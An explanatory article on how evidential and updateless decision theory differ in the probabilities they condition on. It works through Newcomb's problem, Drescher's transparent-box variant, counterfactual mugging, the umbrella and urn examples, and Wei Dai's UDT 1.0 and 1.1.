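# Updateless decision theory and evidential decision theory: how their probability calculations differ

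## What are evidential and updateless decision theory?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are rules for choosing rationally under uncertainty. Both rank an agent's options by how well she can expect things to go, given that she takes them. Under EDT, she first takes all her observations into account and then chooses the best act, whereas under UDT she chooses the response to those observations that she would have rated highest before making them.

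The classic statement of EDT is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum. The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions, but to different choices in some odd puzzles, many of which involve someone who predicts what the agent will do.

### Some terms

An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) simplifies by treating a dollar as one unit of utility throughout. On that assumption, accepting a free ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails, has an expected utility of 5.

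The *conditional probability* of S given A, written P(S | A), is P(S & A) divided by P(A). The probability that a fair die shows a six is 1/6, but it is 1/3 given that the die shows an even number. The ratio is undefined when P(A) is zero, so an agent who is certain that she will not perform an act cannot use this formula to evaluate it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the conditioning matters with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, that in both cases she will have had more fun if she didn't study, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whether or not she studies. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she doesn't. If she studies, she values a pass at 1 and a fail at −8; if she doesn't, the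 extra fun raises these values to 5 and −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

An agent's *prior* consists of the probabilities she holds before an observation. Her *posterior* consists of the probabilities she holds after updating by Bayes' rule, which means conditioning the prior on what she observed. Suppose she draws two balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls. Her prior probability that the second ball will be red is 1/2. If she sees that the first is red, her posterior probability is 4/9.

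A *policy* assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, for example "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it at home if the sky is clear". With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies, including two that ignore the sky. A *predictor* forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. A 99% accurate predictor is right about 99% of the people who choose one way and 99% of those who choose the other.

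### Evidential and causal decision theory

An agent who follows EDT picks the act a for which this sum is largest:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and x is everything the agent has observed so far. The probabilities are therefore posterior probabilities, further conditioned on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule in essentially this form, but omit x when the agent observes nothing during the problem.

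Much of the rule's appeal comes from how Jeffrey derived it. He treated acts as propositions, such as "I take the umbrella". His single principle is that the desirability of any proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition holds. Applied to an act, this principle gives the formula above. An agent who maximises it chooses the act she would most like to be true of her, and as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, an opponent of EDT has to accept that a rational agent will sometimes choose a less desirable option over a more desirable one. EDT also needs no notion of cause, which some philosophers consider too unclear to base a theory on. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, defends the theory as a recommendation to think about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

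Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. She considers what would happen if she performed the act, which can differ from what she should expect on learning that she has performed it.

Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, compared V (value), which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, with U (utility), which measures how effective the act is in getting the agent what she wants. They argued that agents should maximise U. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, U is based on a proposal Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, which was to replace the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain".

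The two quantities are equal for the student, because studying is evidence of passing by being a cause of it. They differ when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Suppose an agent believes this, values smoking at +1 and cancer at −10, and puts her chance of cancer at 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so she should abstain, even though she believes that abstaining does not protect her. Under CDT, she should smoke, because she gains 1 by smoking whether or not she carries the gene.

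Many philosophers count this against EDT. Its defenders answer that the numbers are unrealistic. If the gene works through a craving, an agent who notices her craving already has the evidence about her genes, and smoking gives her no more. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT also recommends smoking. This reply is called the "tickle defence", where the tickle is the craving. It requires the agent to update on everything she knows about herself before she chooses, a step that UDT removes.

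### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of conflict between the two theories, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

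| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT each row gets its own probabilities, because the agent's choice is evidence about the forecast:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she takes one box, because she expects it to pay far more. Given these payoffs, she would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

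Under CDT, the act cannot influence the contents of the opaque box, so both rows get the same probabilities. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two after more than fifty years of argument. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wishes her well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty, so the agent can take both without waiting for the advice. Two-boxers also deny that the one-boxers' wealth is a reason to take one box, just as the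 fact that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers is no reason to buy a business-class ticket in order to become rich.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial compromise that some causal theorists offer. They agree that a rational person who foresaw the problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition would prompt the predictor to fill it. But they still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational. On this view, the best disposition can lead to an act that isn't the best, so a theory of rational choice must specify whether it evaluates dispositions or acts.

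EDT and UDT give the same answer here because the agent observes nothing that bears on the forecast between learning the rules and making her choice. She sees the $1,000, but she would have seen it in any case. Her prior and posterior are therefore the same, and with only one possible observation, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. Using UDT, she calculates the same expected values, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one box.

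The agreement depends on the second box being opaque. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent hands over £100,000, and an agent who follows EDT pays. She knows that once she has seen inside, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. But before she looks, the fact that she will take both boxes is evidence that the predictor left the second box empty, so she prefers to pay to keep the contents hidden.

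### How updateless decision theory arose

*Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, describes a predictor who asks an agent for $100 after she loses a coin toss. If she had won, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she was the sort of person who pays after losing. Being that sort of person looks like an excellent idea before the toss, but once she has lost, paying only costs her $100. Nesov asked his readers whether handing over the money could count as "an example of winning".

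Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed on 13 August, with Nesov's puzzle as its first example. Another contributor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been alluding for some time to an unpublished "timeless decision theory". Dai did not expect to see it soon, so he put together his own theory from ideas already circulating on the forum.

He stated it in terms of programs. He modeled the agent's way of deciding as a program that takes all her memories and sensations as input and returns her decision as output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points. When the agent chooses, she settles what her program returns on a given input everywhere that the same computation takes place, including in a predictor who forecasts her decision by working through her reasoning. She considers each possible output, estimates how the world-program would run if that were the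 output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

In most theories of choice, the agent first uses her input to rule out every world in which she saw something else, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai left that step out. Dai's agent uses the input to identify which of her possible decisions she is now making, and the worlds in which she saw something else keep the weight they had. She can often ignore those worlds because nothing in them depends on what she does here. Dai used an urn with five red and five white balls to show that ordinary learning still works after this change. An agent who wants the best average score for her forecasts of each draw will still forecast a 4/9 chance of red after one red ball is drawn, because that response scores best over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

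The word "updateless" appears in Dai's post only in a note he added later, which mentions the name that the idea "came to be called". *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page begun by Issa Rice, traces the idea to an email that Dai sent to a mailing list in March 2006 and later described as a "proto-UDT". The same page dates Dai's main revision to 18 February 2010. The revision, UDT 1.1, picks the whole policy at once, whereas the first version, now known as UDT 1.0, picks the response to one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares list the philosophers David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among those who had explored similar ideas.

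If we set aside the programs, we can read UDT as EDT applied to a policy and evaluated using only the agent's initial knowledge. An agent who follows EDT asks how glad she would be to learn that she performs an act, given everything she now knows. An agent who follows UDT can ask almost the same question, which is how glad she would be to learn that she responds to this observation in this way, given only what she knew at the start. Both agents count what their choice indicates as well as what it brings about, so both leave the $1,000 in its box.

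Dai's post instead describes the theory in terms of the logical consequences of a program's output. He relied on a "mathematical intuition" to estimate those consequences but did not specify it, and he called the treatment of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. One candidate method for estimating them is to apply ordinary conditioning to the prior. When the options are policies, this gives *updateless EDT*, in which an agent chooses the policy with the highest prior expected utility, conditional on being an agent who has that policy.

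## Which probabilities does each theory use?

If we read UDT as updateless EDT, then under both theories an agent should maximise a conditional expectation, but the theories differ in what she conditions on. In the formulas below, o is an observation (in the earlier formula for EU(a) it was an outcome), and E[U | …] is expected utility given whatever follows the bar.

EDT: having observed o, perform the act a with the highest E[U | O = o, A = a].

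Updateless EDT: find the policy π with the highest E[U | policy = π], then perform π(o), the act that π assigns to o.

Both calculations start from the same prior, but an updateless agent uses her observation only after she has chosen a policy, to look up the act it assigns. A policy can still assign different acts to different observations, and good policies usually do.

### Splitting a policy's value by observation

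To compare the two formulas, we can break the second into one term for each observation the agent might make:

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · E[U | o, π]

The first factor in each term is the prior probability that she will observe o, given that she has policy π. The second is how well she can expect to do if she has that policy and observes o. The formula is the ordinary rule for averaging over cases.

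Take the agent with the umbrella. Suppose the sky is grey on 30% of mornings, and it rains on 60% of grey days and 10% of clear ones. Carrying an umbrella costs her 1 unit of utility, and getting caught in the rain without one costs her 5. On a grey day, then, taking the umbrella is worth −1 and leaving it is worth −3. On a clear day the figures are −1 and −0.5. The policy of taking it only under a grey sky is worth

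0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.65

Always taking the umbrella is worth −1, never taking it −1.25, and taking it only under a clear sky −1.6. The updateless agent chooses to always take it, sees that the sky is grey, and takes her umbrella.

An agent who follows EDT also takes the umbrella, but she uses only one term of the sum. She has seen a grey sky, so she drops the clear-sky term and raises the weight on the grey-sky term from 0.3 to 1. Taking the umbrella then has a value of −1, and leaving it has a value of −3. Strictly, she conditions on an act and not on a policy, so her value for taking the umbrella is an average over all the policies that assign that act to a grey sky. The averaging changes nothing here because those policies all have the same value on a grey day.

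### When the two must agree

The umbrella problem has two features that together guarantee agreement.

1. P(o | π) is the same for every policy. The agent's plans about umbrellas are no evidence about the colour of the sky.
2. E[U | o, π] depends on the policy only through π(o). How she fares on a grey day depends on what she does on grey days, and what she would have done on a clear day makes no difference.

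With the first condition we can write P(o) in place of P(o | π), and with the second we can write E[U | o, π(o)] in place of E[U | o, π]. The value of a policy becomes

E[U | π] = Σ P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)]

Each act now appears in exactly one term, and changing it leaves all the other terms as they were. The agent can therefore find the best policy one observation at a time, by choosing whichever act maximises E[U | o, a]. That is exactly what EDT tells her to do once she has observed o. The weight P(o) multiplies the value of every act in its term by the same positive number, so it can't change which act comes out on top. (If two acts tie, either theory permits both, and if P(o) is zero, the updateless calculation places no restriction on her response to o.)

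The second condition fails in counterfactual mugging, where the prize for winning the toss depends on what the agent would do after losing it.

Both conditions can hold in problems that involve a predictor. They hold trivially in the standard Newcomb problem, because there is only one possible observation. The two theories can therefore agree even when the agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world.

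The two conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. They describe an agent who acts once, or whose acts have separate payoffs. If she acts several times, her early acts can affect what she sees later, as when she opens a drawer and looks inside. The first condition then fails, but this need not make the theories disagree. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a LessWrong post by AlephNeil, deals with this by drawing decision problems as trees, in which some branching points are the player's moves and others are chance events. If a finite tree contains only these two kinds and the player forgets nothing, she can solve it with ordinary updating by working backwards from her last move. AlephNeil attributed the trouble to a third kind of branching point, where the path taken depends on the player's strategy whether or not she has carried it out yet. He compared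 these points to "telepathic robots" that can see into her mind before she acts.

### Dai's urn

Dai's example uses an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability q that the next ball will be red. She scores log₂ q if it is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, and she wants the highest expected total. A forecast of 1/2 always scores −1. A forecast close to 1 scores nearly 0 if the ball is red and far below −1 if it is white.

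Consider what she should say after one red ball. A Bayesian learner says 4/9, and an updateless agent has to get there from the prior. Before any draws, the probability that the first two balls will be red and red is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the probability of red and then white is 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. In all other orders the first ball is white, and she never makes this particular forecast. Her choice of q therefore contributes

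2/9 · log₂ q + 5/18 · log₂(1 − q)

to her prior expected score. This sum is highest when q and 1 − q are in the same ratio as the two weights, which is 4 to 5, so q = 4/9. The Bayesian divided 2/9 by 1/2 to get this number. The updateless agent never divided by anything. The factor of 1/2 is present in both of her weights, and it has no effect on where the maximum falls.

The same reasoning works after any sequence of draws, because her forecasts don't affect the order of the balls and she scores each one separately. In Dai's sample run in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The first three forecasts were 0.5, 0.44 and 0.375, and the last three were 0 because no red balls were left. The total score was −7.98, which these forecasts earn in every run because there are 252 equally likely orders of colours and log₂(1/252)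 is −7.98. An agent who ignored the draws and forecast 1/2 each time would score −10.

Dai also described a crude way to approximate these forecasts without any updating. The agent generates a random table with a forecast for every possible history and calculates the table's average score over the possible orders. It repeats this many times and keeps the best table. This is a search over policies using the prior, and the resulting policy behaves as if the agent were learning.

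### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A predictor can make the first condition fail by letting the forecast determine what the agent sees. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such a case, which they credit to Gary Drescher. It is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box *on seeing it full*, and otherwise leaves it empty. The forecast is 99% accurate, as before. Suppose the agent sees the million.

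Under EDT, she updates on what she sees and compares two figures:

E[U | full, one box] = 1,000,000

E[U | full, both boxes] = 1,001,000

So she takes both boxes. The predictor's accuracy appears in neither line because, once she can see the money, the forecast gives her no further evidence about whether it is there.

An updateless agent compares policies, and for her the accuracy matters a great deal. If her policy is to take one box on seeing it full, the prior probability that she will see it full is 0.99. If her policy is to take both, that probability is 0.01. If she sees an empty box she may as well take the $1,000, since the predictor pays no attention to what she would do in that case. The two policies that matter are worth:

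One box if full, both if empty: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Always both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She takes one box, with the other $1,000 in plain view.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same calculation for a predictor of any accuracy. It concerns functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's close relative of UDT, which also favours one box here. An agent who follows it earns slightly more on average than in the standard Newcomb problem ($10 more at 99% accuracy), because she can take the $1,000 when she sees that the predictor has wrongly left the box empty. With the amounts used here, the one-boxing policy earns more on average if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. Below that, the updateless agent also takes both boxes, even though her policy is still evidence about what she will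 see.

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the expected payoffs without assuming how the agent would respond to an empty box. If q is her probability of taking both boxes in that case, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + $10q, and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q. One-boxing is therefore worth over $979,000 more, whatever q is. They get these figures by imagining a change in the output of the agent's decision function, but conditioning the prior gives the same figures here.

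The $979,010 gap between the two policies has two parts, and EDT leaves out the first. The first is the gain from changing what the agent is likely to see. Moving 0.98 of probability from an empty box, where she gets $1,000, to a full one, where she gets $1,000,000, is worth 0.98 × $999,000 = $979,020. The second is the loss from giving up $1,000 when she sees a full box. This has probability 0.01 under the always-both policy, so the loss is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. Under EDT, once she has seen a full box, its probability is 1 whatever she does, so the gain disappears and the loss grows to $1,000.

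### How much depends on certainty

Having some evidence about the contents is not enough to make an agent who follows EDT take both boxes. Suppose the glass is cloudy, so that a full box looks full 99% of the time and an empty one looks empty 99% of the time. The predictor now fills the box if it predicts that she will take only that box when it *looks* full. She looks at the box, and it looks full.

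If she takes one box, either the box is full and looks full (0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801), or it is empty but looks full through the glass (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Her probability that it is full is therefore 0.9801/0.9802, or about 0.9999. If she takes both, the corresponding figures are 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.99 × 0.01, which are equal, so her probability that the box is full is only 1/2. The expected value of taking one box is about $999,900 and that of taking both is $501,000, so under EDT she takes one box.

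With these payoffs, she switches to taking both only when what she sees through the glass is wrong less than about once in 99,000 looks. EDT and updateless EDT therefore disagree in Drescher's problem only when her observation is so reliable that her choice can hardly change her beliefs about the money.

A perfect predictor causes a different difficulty. Nobody ever takes both boxes after seeing the second one full, so EDT would have the agent condition on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves out acts with probability zero. Only one-boxing remains, so the same agent takes both boxes when the predictor is 99.9999% accurate and one box when it is 100% accurate. The updateless calculation has no such jump. Under the policy of always taking both boxes, the full-box case has probability zero and adds nothing to the expected value, so the policy is worth $1,000.

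### The same agent before and after looking

The same evidentialist can make both calculations at different times. Before she sees the boxes, she has no observation to condition on. If someone offers her the chance to bind herself to a policy at that point, binding herself is an act, so under EDT she compares $990,010 with $11,000, just as she would under updateless EDT. She would commit to taking one box, and would regret the commitment as soon as she saw the million.

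*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls this earlier standpoint *ex ante*. The *ex ante* question is what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. On the updateless view, she should act as though she had made that commitment, even if nobody ever offered it to her.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent who chooses policies has the advantage whenever the two methods differ. She can always imitate an agent who conditions on observations, since conditioning and then acting is itself a policy she can choose. An agent who conditions on observations can't always imitate her. In Drescher's problem, EDT amounts to the always-both policy, which is one of her options and is worth $11,000.

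This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. The updateless agent picks the item on the list with the highest prior expected utility, so no other item can have a higher one. An evidentialist who is looking at a full box can accept all of these figures and still ask why an average that includes the case where the box is empty should matter to her now. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the most common view of the transparent problem is that taking both boxes is rational. They answer that 99 out of 100 agents inclined to do so will find the box empty, but this too is only what she could expect before she looked.

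Philosophers have a similar dispute about agents who can't bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described cases in which standard decision theory leads such agents through a sequence of choices to disaster. They argued that this doesn't count against a decision rule if the agent would have avoided the disaster by binding herself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) traces what this defence would imply for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting the defence. If Meacham is right, it is at least fair to count the $11,000 against EDT, but if the other three are right, the figure shows only that commitments can be worth having.

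To do better, the updateless agent must compare policies without first updating on the full box. If she updates first, every policy that assigns one box to a full box is worth $1,000,000 and every policy that assigns both is worth $1,001,000, so she takes both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point when explaining its preference for the word "updatelessness" over "policy selection". It suggests treating all the theories it compares as ways of calculating the expected utility of following a decision rule, where some condition on the current observation and others don't.

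*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives two versions of EDT for agents who act and observe repeatedly. The agent conditions on her next act in one version and on her entire remaining policy in the other. In both, she also conditions on everything that has happened so far. When allowed to look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, both agents refuse, because an agent who looked would go on to take both boxes. If looking carries no penalty and doesn't itself change the forecast, an updateless agent has no reason to avoid it, because one of her available policies is to look and take one box whatever she sees.

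### Changing what the predictor forecasts

Drescher's problem specifies that the predictor forecasts the agent's response to a *full* box. It would not be enough to say that the predictor forecasts whether she will take one box or two. Suppose her policy is to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. If the predictor expects her to take one box and so fills the second, she takes both. If the predictor expects her to take both and so leaves the second empty, she takes one. Acting on either forecast makes it false, so nobody could forecast her act with 99% accuracy. Forecasting her response to a full box avoids this problem, because her policy determines that response whatever she ends up seeing.

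But the predictor could just as well forecast her response to an *empty* box, and fill the box if the forecast is that she would take only that box on seeing it empty. Or the predictor could require one-boxing in both cases. Keeping the same amounts and 99% accuracy about whether she meets the requirement, the prior expected utilities are:

| Policy | Predictor tests response to a full box | Predictor tests response to an empty box | Predictor requires one-boxing in both cases |
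|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Always both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The best policy is different in each column. An EDT agent takes both boxes in every column, whether the box she sees is full or empty. If it is full, she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and if it is empty, she compares $0 with $1,000. The predictor's rule affects only the probabilities of the two observations, and by the time she chooses, she has already assigned 1 to the observation she made and 0 to the other.

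In the empty-box version, the updateless agent agrees with EDT when the box is full. The predictor hasn't tested that response, so the agent takes the extra $1,000, for a total of $1,001,000. If she finds the box empty, though, her policy is to take only that box, so she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. This happens to 1% of the agents with that policy, and the other 99% get $1,001,000 each.

This is harder to accept than giving up $1,000 to leave with a million, and the arithmetic is different too. In the full-box version, the term for the observation she actually made is enough to favour one-boxing, as long as it keeps its prior weight. That term is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 if she takes one box and 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 10,010 if she takes both. EDT ranks two-boxing higher only because it divides each figure by the probability of seeing a full box given that response.

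In the empty-box version, the term for what she saw favours taking both boxes even at its prior weight. It is 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 if she takes both and $0 if she takes one. Her only reason to leave the $1,000 comes from the full-box term, which is $990,990 under her policy and $10,010 under the always-both policy. She can see that the box is empty, so she knows that the case this term describes didn't happen.

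## Should the agent condition on an act, on a conditional or on a whole policy?

Updateless EDT has the agent condition on having a certain policy, but she could avoid updating without doing this. Under EDT, she conditions on both what she has observed and the act she is considering. If she leaves out the observation, she still has to decide what to condition on instead.

She can't simply delete the observation and compare E[U | A = a] for each act. Suppose the agent with the umbrella expects to take it on 90% of grey days and leave it on 90% of clear ones. In her prior, "clear and I leave it" has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and "grey and I leave it" has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Leaving it is then worth

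(0.63 × (−0.5) + 0.03 × (−3)) / 0.66 = −0.61

and taking it is worth −1. So she leaves her umbrella at home while looking at a grey sky, because leaving it is excellent evidence that the sky is clear.

She therefore needs to condition on a proposition about how she responds to the observation, such as "I respond to a grey sky by leaving my umbrella". There are several ways to make that precise.

### One response at a time

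In UDT 1.0, the agent evaluates her possible responses to the observation she has made. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. With o for the observation and a for the response, the value of a response is

EU(a, o) = Σ M(o, a, h) · U(h)

The sum is over possible histories of the world, h. M is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified, and M(o, a, h) is the probability that the history would be h if the agent responded to o with a. For each pair of o and a, these probabilities must add up to 1. McAllister put no other substantial restriction on M.

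An agent using UDT 1.0 takes one box in the transparent-box problem where the predictor tests only her response to a full box, because she still counts histories in which she observes something other than what she actually sees.

In UDT 1.1, M takes a whole policy in place of the observation and response:

EU(π) = Σ M(π, h) · U(h)

As McAllister points out, an agent who remembers which policy was best never needs to calculate another expected utility.

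### The failure that led to UDT 1.1

Choosing the best response to each observation does not always produce the best policy, although Dai had assumed it would. In one problem, an agent sees how a fair coin landed and then asks for either $10 or $20. A reliable predictor works out what she would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way. If the two answers match, she gets the amount she asked for. Otherwise she gets nothing.

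Suppose the coin lands heads. She is 90% sure that she would have asked for $10 on tails, and she doesn't think her answer now is evidence about that. Under UDT 1.0 she compares:

Ask for $10: 0.9 × $10 = $9

Ask for $20: 0.1 × $20 = $2

She asks for $10. If she holds the same belief about heads when the coin lands tails, she asks for $10 then too, so she always gets $10. Under UDT 1.1 she compares four policies and asks for $20, because always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and the two policies with different answers are worth nothing.

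Updating does not cause this failure, since an agent who follows EDT and has the same beliefs also gets $9 and $2 after seeing heads. The agent fails because the value of her answer on heads depends on her answer on tails, which she predicts although she could choose it.

UDT 1.0 doesn't always fail here. She would ask for $20 if she were less than two-thirds sure that her other answer was $10, or if she thought the two answers were closely linked. For example, if she is 95% confident that her other answer matches whichever answer she gives now, asking for $10 is worth $9.50 and asking for $20 is worth $19. Dai had been relying on such links, since the same program produces both answers.

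In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, Dai gives a problem where such links don't help. Two copies of an agent want the same thing. One sees the number 1, the other sees 2, and each must answer A or B. They succeed only if their answers differ. The more confident each copy is that the other reasons as she does, the more she expects them to give the same answer, whether she answers A or B. If both break the tie alphabetically, both answer A and fail.

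Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares policies without using her number. Two of the four policies succeed: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies break the tie by alphabetical order, and because neither has used her number yet, both choose the first policy. Each then looks up her own number in it, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B.

One can defend UDT 1.0 by choosing M carefully. Suppose M assigns probability 1 to the copy who sees 1 answering A, and probability 1 to the copy who sees 2 answering B. Each copy then does best by giving the answer M predicts for her, so they succeed and M's predictions turn out to be right. But an M with A and B swapped would do equally well, and nothing in the problem favours one over the other. Whoever wrote M has therefore done the coordinating for the two copies, and could also have written an M that makes them fail.

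A better defence is to put general requirements on M that don't mention which answers succeed. For example, M might have to assign probability 1 to the truth about what happens if a copy gives her actual answer, and about what would happen if she alone gave the other one. In Dai's problem, exactly two versions of M meet this requirement, and both lead to success. In the coin problem, however, an M that assigns probability 1 to her asking for $10 on both sides also meets it. Given that she asks for $10 on tails, $10 is her best answer on heads, and vice versa. She therefore gets half of what she could have had, even though M is correct about everything.

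If we treat the agent on heads and the agent on tails as two players with the same interests, asking for $10 twice is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only her own answer. When players share the same interests, the best policy is always an equilibrium, but worse policies can be equilibria too. An agent who considers changing only one response at a time can therefore get stuck with a poor policy.

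The remedy takes a lot of computation. With two possible acts, an agent using UDT 1.0 compares two responses, however many observations she might have made. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares 1,024 policies if there are ten possible observations, and over a million if there are twenty. If each observation is a record of ten coin tosses, there are 1,024 possible observations, and the number of policies has 309 digits. Nobody could compare that many policies one by one, so UDT 1.1 is better read as a standard for what the agent should choose than as a procedure for choosing it.

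### Conditioning on a conditional

An evidentialist might keep UDT 1.0's focus on a single response but replace M with ordinary conditional probabilities. She then needs to know what it means to condition on "if I observe o, I do a".

The simplest reading of the conditional is the *material implication*, which is false only when she observes o and does something else. That implication is an ordinary event, so she can condition on it by ruling out the cases where it is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

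Suppose an agent has two possible observations, o₁ and o₂, and two possible acts, a₁ and a₂, and her prior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Conditioning on "if o₁ then a₁" rules out o₁ with a₂ and leaves the other three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. Only one of them contains o₁, so deciding how to respond to o₁ lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/3, even though nothing in the problem links her choice to what she observes.

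In this example, "if o₁ then a₂" lowers the probability of o₁ by the same amount, so the comparison between the acts might still be correct. It may be wrong when she expects one act more than the other. In the umbrella example, with the same habits as before, she takes the umbrella on 10% of clear days, so her average value for a clear day is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.55.

If she conditions on "if the sky is grey, I leave the umbrella", she rules out the grey days on which she takes it, which have probability 0.27. The probability of a grey sky falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. If she conditions on "if the sky is grey, I take the umbrella", she rules out only 0.03, and the probability of a grey sky is 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28. The two responses are worth:

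Leave it if grey: 0.041 × (−3) + 0.959 × (−0.55) = −0.65

Take it if grey: 0.278 × (−1) + 0.722 × (−0.55) = −0.68

In a problem with no predictor, the material implication "if the sky is grey, the agent leaves her umbrella at home" is true on every clear day, whatever she would have done under a grey sky. Conditioning on it therefore keeps all the clear days and removes the grey days on which she takes the umbrella. The less often she leaves it at home under a grey sky, the more grey days this removes.

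A different reading changes the conditional probability itself. She looks for a new distribution, Q, in which the probability of a₁ given o₁ is 1 and which otherwise stays as close as possible to her prior, P. A standard measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q)

The sum is over all the possible cases, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. The measure isn't symmetric, so it matters whether she minimises D(P‖Q) or D(Q‖P). There are three natural ways to proceed:

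- She can minimise D(Q‖P), requiring that Q(a₁ | o₁) = 1. This gives the same result as the material implication, so the probability of o₁ falls to 1/3.
- She can minimise D(P‖Q), requiring that Q(a₁ | o₁) = x, and let x approach 1. She has to approach the limit gradually because D(P‖Q) is infinite when Q gives no probability to a case that P considers possible. The probability of o₁ stays at 1/2.
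- She can minimise D(P‖Q), requiring that Q(o₁ & a₂) = x, and let x approach 0. The probability of o₁ falls to 1/3 again.

All three agree with Bayes' rule when what she learns is an ordinary event, such as the colour of a ball. Here they result in two different distributions:

| | Prior | Conditioning on the material implication | Raising P(a₁ given o₁) to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
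| o₁ and a₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o₂ and a₁ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o₂ and a₂ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total for o₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

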